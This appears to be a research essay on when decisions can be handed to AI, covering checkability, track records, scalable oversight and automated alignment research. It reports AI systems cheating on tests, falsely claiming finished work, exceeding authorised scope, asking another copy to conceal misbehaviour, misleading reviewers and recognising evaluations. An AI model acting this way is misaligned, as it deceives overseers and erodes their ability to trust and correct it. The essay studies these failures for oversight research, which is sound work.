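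But nobody picks proposals at random. Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to human authors, who do sometimes write good proposals. Wentworth answered that a person can examine her own reasoning as well as the finished text, whereas an AI may reason so differently that it would find it easier to fake a humanlike explanation than to actually reason that way. Christiano thinks the length of the review matters most. If the review is short, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work, but he expects good work to become easier for many tasks if the review is long and includes well-informed critics.

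As both describe their disagreement, Wentworth holds that evaluation is no easier than production until the evaluator is nearly perfect, while Christiano thinks that each improvement in evaluation makes delegation more attractive. The history of encryption supports parts of both views. One participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good design, and nobody has yet proved AES secure. Christiano still thinks it clear that recognising a good encryption scheme is easier than creating one. The guess and Christiano's view can both be right, because only the guess counts the effort of learning to check.

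### One property that nobody can check

Wentworth makes a narrower argument that doesn't require most things to be hard to check. He says that if even one necessary property is hard to check, people can't safely outsource the work, however easily they can check everything else. His examples for AI systems include whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it is building another AI, and whether its idea of "human" matches ours in unfamiliar situations.

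Suppose a system needs ten properties, and each has an independent 5% chance of being absent. Without checks, the chance that at least one is missing is about 40%. Perfect checks on nine of them reduce that to 5%, and reducing it further requires work on the tenth.

Whether 5% is acceptable depends on the stakes and on reversibility. A shop could accept it for a refund agent, because the shop would notice the losses and repair them. For an AI system powerful enough to do permanent harm, 5% may be far too high. An uncheckable property therefore blocks delegation only when an undetected failure would be grave and hard to undo.

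Critics of Wentworth add that some properties can be partly checked. Developers can detect some forms of deception, for example. A developer that catches a simple form can study it to find subtler ones, or stop building systems in the way that produced it. Others answer that a capable enough system would defeat the remaining checks, and that the evidence might look reassuring until it failed.

Wentworth's argument also explains how the selection effect can work within a single task. People can outsource whatever is easy to check, so a necessary property that is hard to check becomes the main obstacle to finishing the job. An institute could delegate the budget, timetable and legal review of a research programme, but it would still have to judge whether the science is worth doing.

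### Checking as the scarce input

Economists have begun to model a world in which AI does the work cheaply and people are needed to check it. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge grow, but the cost of checking the work falls slowly because it depends on human time and on how long results take to appear.

Suppose AI does a task for $100 and a person checks it for $50. If the cost of the task halves every year and the cost of checking falls by 5% a year, after five years the task costs about $3 and the check about $39. Checking has gone from a third of the total cost to over 90%. By then, the number of results that people can use depends on how many they can check.

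Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Junior staff become experts partly through routine work, so a firm that automates it trains fewer people who could later judge AI's output. Senior staff who write down what they know for use as training data also help AI replace them. The theory assumes that checking will still depend on human time. If AI cut the cost of reliable checking as quickly as the cost of work, the gap between the two would not widen. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can simply check AI, because the models may miss the same errors.

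Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, model software as a series of stages, from lines of code through to public releases. At each stage, the output of the previous one has to be combined with more work, some of which is review. If *a* is the amount that AI produces at a stage and *h* the hours a person spends reviewing it, the usable amount is

min(*a*, *φ* · *h*),

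where *φ* is how much AI output a person can review in an hour. If AI produces 100 units and the reviewer has time for 30, only 30 count.

The model also limits how much extra code can achieve when work at the next stage stays fixed. The limit depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. At the value of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimate, code and later human work are poor substitutes. Let *θ* be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage produces 1% more. Even unlimited output from the previous stage then multiplies this stage's output by at most

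(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3).

If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by about 21%, which is most of the 26% gain that unlimited code would bring.

### What two studies of programmers found

Demirer and colleagues tested their model on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each person who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, then compared changes in the two groups' output. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, which complete lines as a developer types, work alongside the developer, and work on their own, respectively.

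| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI raised the number of commits, which are small steps in development, by 180%, but raised releases, which people can install, by only 30%. Similarly, the number of new apps in app stores rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't, and a larger share failed to find even a modest audience.

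This pattern is consistent with a shortage of checking, but the study can't separate that from other causes. Later stages also involve design, coordination and deciding what is worth building. The model assumes that unreviewed AI output is useless, so its fit to the data isn't evidence for that claim. Teams may also put more into each release, which a count of releases would miss. For the app stores, Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not yet found them. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and matching and a comparison with non-AI tools reduce the resulting bias but don't remove it.

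In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one software company, where they could observe reviews directly. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To isolate the effect of AI, they compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with that of colleagues whose use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is a smaller gain of about 46%, most of which built up over months of use.

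The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People reviewed more pull requests after the mandate, even though they reviewed a smaller share of them. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. Applying the later shares to 310 pull requests gives about 211 reviewed and 99 unreviewed. The number reviewed therefore more than doubled, while the number unreviewed rose ninefold. Much of the extra human review consisted of approvals without a comment, although those reviewers may still have read the code.

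The company increased its output partly by relaxing code review. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, the unreviewed code would have added nothing to output, but this company merged it and its customers presumably used it. That is closer to what Catalini and colleagues describe, where firms deploy unchecked work and bear the hidden costs later or pass them on.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The comparisons between developers are stronger evidence than the review figures, which track one company over time without a comparison group. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI budgets and had many new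 projects, so its gains are likely to be larger than those elsewhere.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. When the changes were written only by people, these contributors waited longer than core members. The two studies agree despite their different settings, which suggests that light review of AI-written code isn't limited to one company.

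None of this directly tests whether valuable decisions are harder to check. Code with tests is among the more checkable kinds of work, and He and colleagues recorded a shortage of reviewers' time. Reviewers can run short of time because there is so much to check, even if each check is easy.

### The cost of refusing what one cannot check

An organisation that rejects every proposal it can't check would permanently give up "some large space of possible things your AI could do", as Christiano put it in an interview. He gave the example of an AI that recommends a particular design for a particle accelerator, with an argument about physics that no person can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or reject it because they don't understand it.

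The loss from refusing proposals that people can't check depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a laboratory receives 100 design proposals a year from an AI and can't follow the reasoning behind 40 of them. A good design gains $1 million and a bad one loses $5 million. If 10% of the 40 are bad, accepting them all gains an average of $400,000 each, so refusing them gives up $16 million a year. If 20% are bad, accepting them all loses $8 million a year. Accepting and refusing come out equal when one in six is bad, but the laboratory can't easily measure the share of bad designs among proposals it doesn't understand. As with refused loans, it never learns how the rejected designs would have turned out.

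In the accelerator example, people may be unable to follow the argument but still able to check the result, because an accelerator either reaches its planned energy or doesn't. A laboratory could first build a small section of the machine, which would give evidence about the design without requiring anyone to understand the physics. Refusing the design because no one can follow the argument would then needlessly give up its benefits. A ten-year research programme can't be tested as quickly.

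People already act on other people's judgements without being able to check them. A board that appoints a chief scientist can't verify her view of the field, so it relies on her intentions, her record and her reputation. The 2022 discussion included a similar point about alignment proposals. Reviewers who accept a colleague's work partly trust that the colleague hasn't tried to deceive them, and they can't yet assume the same of an AI.

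### Where the link holds and where it fails

The evidence supports a moderate link between how valuable a decision is and how hard it is to check. The strength of that link is a matter of judgement, because none of these studies ranks decisions by value and then measures how hard each is to check. Decisions with wide scope and long horizons tend to be valuable, and people tend to find out slowly whether they were right. But a decision is easy to check when people can say in advance what a good result would be and see it soon, and neither condition depends on how much the result is worth.

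Valuable decisions are easiest to check when someone has turned the goal into a precise test, as with proofs, chip layouts and grid control, and hardest when most of the work is choosing the goal. The same project often includes both kinds of decision. For example, a mathematician can check the proof of a stated conjecture more easily than she can check whether it was the right conjecture to spend ten years on.

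An organisation can therefore gain a lot by first handing AI the decisions it can check, though how much depends on its business. A shop with a million refunds a year may get most of the gain from decisions it can check today, while a research institute, whose main product is the choice of what to study, may get most of it from decisions it can't.

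## Does a good record on checkable decisions carry over to uncheckable ones?

An AI can build up a good record on a research institute's easily checked decisions even if the institute's most valuable decisions are hard to check. Under the graduated order, that record is evidence about what to hand over next. It is sound evidence for handing over more decisions of the same kind. Using it to hand over decisions that nobody can check also requires assuming that the AI does as well on those, which is difficult to test.

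### What a clean record shows

If an agent errs with probability *p* and its mistakes are independent, the chance of *n* decisions without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is about

3/*n*.

After 1,000 refunds without a mistake, a shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million refunds without a mistake, which would take three years at a million refunds a year. An agent that makes occasional mistakes needs a longer record. According to a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), if the true rate is one in two million, it takes about 7.7 million randomly chosen cases to show that it is below one in a million.

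Building such a record is impractical when either failures or decisions are rare. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) puts the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at about one per 250 million kilometres. An automated car would have to drive 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident to show at 95% confidence that it is no worse than a human driver, and 2.3 billion to show it at 99.99%. The institute would need 107 faultless choices of research programme before delegating, which would take over a thousand years at one choice a decade.

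Shared faults weaken the bound, as they weaken any track record. If a fault lasts all year once it develops, a million clean refunds in one year count as only one observation about such faults, so the shop would need 300 clean years to show that the yearly chance of one is below 1%. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), more successful runs may add no confidence if the tests systematically miss the inputs on which the system fails. An assessor needs other evidence that the tests don't miss those inputs.

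A developer who fixes every known failure still has to worry about types that haven't appeared yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) compares estimating the chance of a new type of failure to estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a species she hasn't seen. The classic estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If 40 types of failure each occurred exactly once in 1,000 test sessions, about 4% of future sessions should bring a new type.

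Li and colleagues developed an upper bound on the chance that the next session contains a new type of failure. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 types. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%, which is still a loose limit. A language model identified the failures, so the exact figures depend on its judgement.

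### Why the record may not carry over

One reason is that the later cases may differ. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) separates failures inside the conditions for which someone tested a system from failures outside them:

*p* = *p*_in × (1 − *q*) + *p*_out × *q*,

where *q* is the share of cases that fall outside. If the shop has shown that *p*_in is below 0.3%, but 2% of claims are of a kind the agent has never handled, the overall error rate could be as high as 2.3%.

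A known change in the mix of cases is easier to handle, because the shop can reweight its results. Suppose the agent gets 0.1% of simple claims and 5% of disputed ones wrong, and 1% of the claims in its record were disputed, so its overall error rate was about 0.15%. If it takes over a queue in which 20% of claims are disputed, the shop should expect an error rate of about 1.1%. But reweighting requires some cases of every type, so a record made up of refunds can't be reweighted to estimate the error rate on research programmes. Li and colleagues similarly extend their bound to a different mix of tasks only if the developer knows how the mix differs and no type of task is vastly more common in use than in testing.

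The skill may differ too, because a check often covers only part of what makes a decision good. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 303 repair tasks, each with a requirement based on a real reviewer's comment, such as keeping an interface compatible with older programs. Of the 644 repairs that passed the tests for the fault itself, 221 (34%) failed the separate tests for the requirement. In March, METR (2026) reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. METR does not treat this result as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

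In both studies someone could find the gap by writing another test or reading the code. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers research tasks on which expert judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train an agent to win reviewers' approval on such tasks, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Developers could train it on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over, but they can't measure whether it did, because they can't reliably score the original tasks.

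An agent may also behave well only where someone checks. A refund agent might learn that auditors look at every claim above $100, and then handle only those claims carefully. This could happen without any intention to deceive if training rewarded care only on audited claims.

For this to happen with tests in general, a model must be able to tell a test from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a simple classifier to try to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages, based on the internal activity of six openly available models. The classifier scored above 0.7 at every model's best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. Reading only the answers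 would therefore reveal little about whether the model had recognised the test.

These results don't show that the models behave differently once they recognise a test. Benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in topic and style, which may account for some of the separation. Still, Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often said it was being tested.

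### Abilities and habits that do carry over

AI systems can transfer some abilities from checkable tasks to ones that are harder to check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 mathematics problems, using a program to reward correct final answers. Its win rate against an older version of GPT-4 on a benchmark of open-ended requests rose from 26.5% to 64.2%, although nothing in its training rewarded good conversation.

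The gain had a limit, however. When Yin and colleagues trained the same model on ordinary chat requests, scoring its answers with a second model that predicts human preferences, its win rate reached 79.4%. Another model of the same size reached only 65%, even though it was trained on 46 times as many checkable questions. A language model judged all these answers, and conversation is also an easier case than research strategy. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about writing, which people can judge fairly well even though it is hard to define rules for.

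Experiments on easier and harder tasks have produced mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on short problems generally helped with longer ones of the same form, but it hardly helped, and sometimes did harm, when the same procedure appeared in a different form. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of models to sort questions from six collections into ten bands of difficulty, then trained models on one band at a time. The further apart two bands were, the less training on one helped with the other, and sometimes it made a model worse. Some earlier studies had found that training on easy questions helped with hard ones almost as much as training on hard questions did.

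Kordi and colleagues also found that measures of difficulty for people, such as school grade, often had little relation to difficulty for models. An organisation that moves from decisions its staff find easy to ones they find hard may therefore misjudge how difficult the new decisions are for the AI. This evidence is indirect because it concerns what models learn from training, not how well a record predicts later decisions.

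There is less evidence about whether habits carry over. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after training on 6,000 examples of code that cheated on its tests, showed no misbehaviour on the paper's main measure of broader misalignment. However, an internal feature that the paper links to a "toxic persona" became more active. The result is mostly reassuring about bad habits, but a good habit learned on code might also fail to carry over to other work.

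A rough calculation shows how much depends on transfer. Suppose the institute's AI has handled 1,000 refunds without a mistake, so its error rate on refunds is at most about 0.3%. Let *t* be the chance that this rate also holds for research programmes, and suppose the rate is otherwise 20%. The institute should then expect an error rate of

*t* × 0.3% + (1 − *t*) × 20%.

If *t*, the probability of transfer, is 50%, the expected error rate is about 10.2%. A record a thousand times as long would reduce it only to 10%. Delegation broke even at an error rate of 2.8%, so the institute would have to be at least 87% sure of transfer, or 86% if the AI had never made a mistake on refunds. After the first thousand refunds, further success lowers the expected error rate by almost nothing, and the institute would do better to look for evidence about *t*.

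Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to gather evidence on transfer. Researchers can have non-experts supervise an AI on tasks that only experts can judge, then ask the experts how well the AI did. They can also use research problems that scientists solved after the AI's training data ended, so that an answer exists but the AI hasn't seen it. Both methods test transfer to decisions that resemble the uncheckable ones but can be checked, so some doubt about *t* would remain.

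### When the record itself is false

A record can be misleading even about the decisions it covers. A lending record, for example, may not show whether refused applicants would have repaid, and other records may rest on faulty tests. An AI system may also score well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. A refund agent judged by how few customers complain could score well by paying every claim, true or false.

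In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. METR also estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

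| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest and equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Scoring cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But any cheating that METR missed would count as success and raise the estimate.

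Bowkis and colleagues note that cheating also seems to get worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. A record from easy tasks, where an agent has little need to cheat, could therefore understate how often it will cheat on hard ones.

Agents also went beyond their authorised scope in 2026. METR describes agents using disallowed strategies in its own tests, as well as incidents reported by OpenAI, including attempts to get round restrictions and to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If an evaluator records only whether the agent completed the task, an agent that broke its limits to do so counts as a success. A useful record would count breaches separately, including those that did no harm. An agent may also ignore the boundary of a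 test, so tests of risky abilities need the same technical limits as real use.

METR is somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI found and reported it. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry more that they had learned to evade detection. An improving record could therefore mean either that models behave better or that they hide misbehaviour better, and the record alone isn't enough to tell which. METR thinks finding out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

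### What a good record does justify

A good record justifies more decisions of the same kind, under the same conditions. For the shop, that means the same model and prompt, the same tools and limits, a similar mix of claims, and checks that the agent can't predict. After 1,000 faultless refunds of up to $50, the shop has good reason to let the agent make thousands more. A new version of the model needs its own record. If auditors choose claims at random and the agent can't tell which ones they will examine, the audit results also apply to the claims nobody examines.

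A bad record on checkable decisions can be a stronger reason for caution on uncheckable ones than a good record is for trust. If a model cheats when people can catch it, they have little reason to expect it to be honest when they can't. This argument is weaker for skill, because a model may fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at ones they find hard.

Since transfer seems strongest between neighbouring tasks, an organisation can also move in small steps and start a new record at each one. The shop could raise its limit from $50 to $75 and check more claims for a while. The institute could let AI choose single experiments, then six-month projects, then two-year pilots. But the institute would make fewer decisions at each step and wait longer to judge them. The upper bound on the error rate would be about 3% after a hundred good choices of experiment, 26% after ten good projects,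 and 95% after one successful ten-year programme.

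## Can AI's checkable work make harder decisions checkable?

An AI's good record on refunds is weak evidence that it will make good decisions about research programmes. An organisation that wants to delegate a hard decision may therefore do better to make that decision easier to check. One proposal is to have AI build the checking tools first, starting with tests and formal proofs, because people or programs can check those. The organisation would delegate other decisions only after good tools had made them easier to check or made more of their mistakes visible.

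If a new tool raised the share of bad programme choices caught in time from one in five to three in five, the institute could tolerate an error rate of 5.2% instead of 2.8%. New tools also help with contract-first decomposition, because a delegator can stop splitting a task sooner with more kinds of check available.

Researchers call these methods scalable oversight, and they aim to let a weaker party, such as a person or a smaller model, reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several, including debate and self-critique. A method helps only if someone can tell whether it works, and can do so more easily than they could check the decision directly.

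### Formal proofs

A mathematician can state a claim in a formal language such as Lean, let an AI write the proof, and have a proof assistant check it. Nobody has to trust the AI or follow its reasoning, and Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of delegation "trustless". But people still have to check that the formal statement captures what they meant, that nobody added an extra assumption, and that the result matters.

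A proof can therefore satisfy the wrong specification. Suppose engineers prove that a refund agent never pays more than the price of the order. An agent that refuses every claim meets this specification. The engineers could add that the agent must pay every valid claim, but then they would have to define "valid" formally, and no proof can establish that a photograph shows a cracked lamp. Such gaps matter a great deal when the stakes are high. If one error in a hundred in the earlier security proof lay in the specification, where the checking program can't find it, the catch rate couldn't exceed 99%. That was low enough to rank the proof behind the research programme.

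In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, one of its two large releases of AI-written mathematics that year. It came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness. Quartz (2026) reported that the release contained no instances of "sorry", the word Lean users write to mark a step they haven't proved.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned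 that some of the others could contain errors.

The day after releasing 722 math papers, OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two others that built on it. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports, while Infobae cites a Scientific American report that credits experts. The 17 papers make up 2.4% of the release, but they include only the problems found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, and some proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

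Formalising a proof can take AI much less time than finding it. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Without a formal proof, experts have to read the argument. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results lack a Lean proof, and one expert spending a week on each would need more than four years. The graduated order could also apply to publishing. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

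Experts would still have had work to do even if every paper had come with a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. A proof also doesn't confirm how an AI found it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it hasn't published the model or the prompts. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

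### Tests that an AI writes

Most software teams check code with tests, and AI can write those too. Kim describes a model that first turns a written request into test cases, then searches for code that passes them. A computer compares the code's output with the expected result for each test input. This comparison doesn't check inputs the tests leave out or requirements the request doesn't mention.

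Kim uses a result from information theory to show that such tests can't add any new information about whether a program is correct, because they are derived from the problem and the program, which together determine the answer. The tests are useful because they reveal in seconds what a person might need hours to work out. If a shop's request doesn't specify whether refunds include postage, an AI can only guess the expected result, and passing the test shows only that the code agrees with the guess.

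A team can measure how good AI-written tests are by planting faults in working code. If the tests catch 97 of 100 planted faults, the team knows roughly what share of such faults they catch. This makes the tests easier to check than the work they will be used to judge. The estimate will be too high if the AI's real mistakes are subtler than the planted ones.

### AI critics

A critic is a model that points out possible flaws in a piece of work to a person, who decides whether they are real. Confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it. If a critic's notes cut the 109-minute reviews in the GDPval study to 40 minutes without lowering their quality, the share of AI results that must be good for using AI to save time would fall from 27% to about 10%.

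When the critic reports a flaw, the reviewer can check that passage, but when it reports none, she can't tell whether the work is sound without reading it all. The critic's reports also steer her attention, so she may read the passages it didn't mention less carefully than she would have without it.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who worked on questions while chatting with an unreliable AI model did substantially better than the model alone and better than people without help. That result supports using AI to assist a human judge, but it comes from models far weaker than today's. People may find it harder to notice when a stronger and more persuasive assistant is wrong.

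### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments before a judge who knows less than they do. A deductive argument fails if any step fails, so the judge may need to examine only the step that the debaters dispute. However, a mistake that both debaters share would go unchallenged.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests debate as a way of training models, with an AI judge supplying the feedback. It compares debates with one turn (an argument), two turns (adding a reply) and three turns (adding a rebuttal). When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, each extra turn kept its verdicts more reliable during training, and the trained model gave more correct answers. The weakened judge with three turns nearly matched the standard judge with two. In preliminary trials, the standard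 judge gained nothing from the third turn, apparently because two turns already kept it reliable.

The choice of judge may matter as much as the number of turns. People corrected their judgements through debate but weaker AI models did not, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't contradict the training experiment, because a judge can stay reliable for longer without changing its mind in response to an argument. But it suggests that a small, cheap model wouldn't give an organisation the same benefit as a human judge. Using human judges, however, brings back the shortage of reviewers' time that debate was meant to ease.

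### How much weaker can the overseer be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent that tries to defeat it. They rated models in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, and compared those ratings with the models' general ability. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_opponent − *E*_overseer)/400)),

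where *E* is a player's rating in the game. A player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. The table gives the overseer's estimated success when the opponent's general ability is 400 points higher, using the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Picks the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% | The overseer |
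| Mafia | Finds the secret opponent among a group of players | 13.5% | The overseer |
| Backdoor code | Spots a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% | The opponent |
| Wargames | Stops a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% | The overseer |

Even in debate, the overseer's success rate is low, since a judge who picked a side by tossing a coin would be right half the time. In all four games, the estimated success rates fall further as the opponent gets stronger.

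Nested oversight is a proposal to check a strong model through intermediate steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a model stronger still. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose checking is a game in which skill rises point for point with general ability, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Against an opponent 400 points more able, it would win 50% of the time in a single step. Two steps of 200 points would each succeed 76% of the time, or 58% together, while three equal steps would succeed 56% of the time. Without the initial advantage, a single step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Smaller steps therefore help only if the checking task favours the overseer, and even then too many steps lower the chance of success.

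The games are a rough guide to real oversight. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, that their hidden functions were often obvious to people, and that acting out an escape is different from escaping. Still, because results varied between the games, an organisation should choose a checking task that favours the overseer. Better models don't help oversight much if the opponent improves as quickly as the overseer.

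### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can do safety research when the results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems found in language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability. Another benchmark remained hidden from the agents.

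The best methods reduced all ten problems, and on the hidden benchmarks the highest-ranked methods beat the untrained models every time. For reward hacking, the best method closed 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 82% for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

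The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and together covered seven of the ten problems. Anthropic reports that for deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. The best of about 150 noisy scores also probably overstates how good the method is. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

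Another experiment came closer to one model improving a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI ability, so the experiment shows little about overseeing a much stronger model.

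People had made these agents' problems checkable by choosing and validating the benchmarks, and the agents then improved the scores. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so building a good set of checks was a substantial part of the work.

In an April experiment on oversight itself, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between weak supervision and correct answers each method recovered. According to the commentary *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents recovered 97% of the gap in five days for $18,000, while two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days. This could be measured only because the correct answers were known. Such a method might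 still help on decisions without known answers, but using it there would again rest on the hope that success on checkable work carries over.

### When checks share a mistake

An AI judge may miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. Suppose an agent gets 10% of decisions wrong and a judge catches 80% of the mistakes, so 2% of decisions are wrong and get through. If the judge would have made half of the agent's mistakes itself and misses all of those, it catches only 40% of the total, and 6% of decisions are wrong and get through. The judge could still catch 80% in a test on another model's mistakes.

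Chen and colleagues' experiment had this weakness. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about its plan. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, powered the agents, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitoring could recognise. None of the methods they reported came from a confirmed cheating attempt, and they note that the agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

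People have blind spots too, and AI can make mistakes people would not expect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for secretly hostile behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py". The file name could reveal to the model that it is being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Human and AI reviewers who miss different things can therefore catch more together than either could alone.

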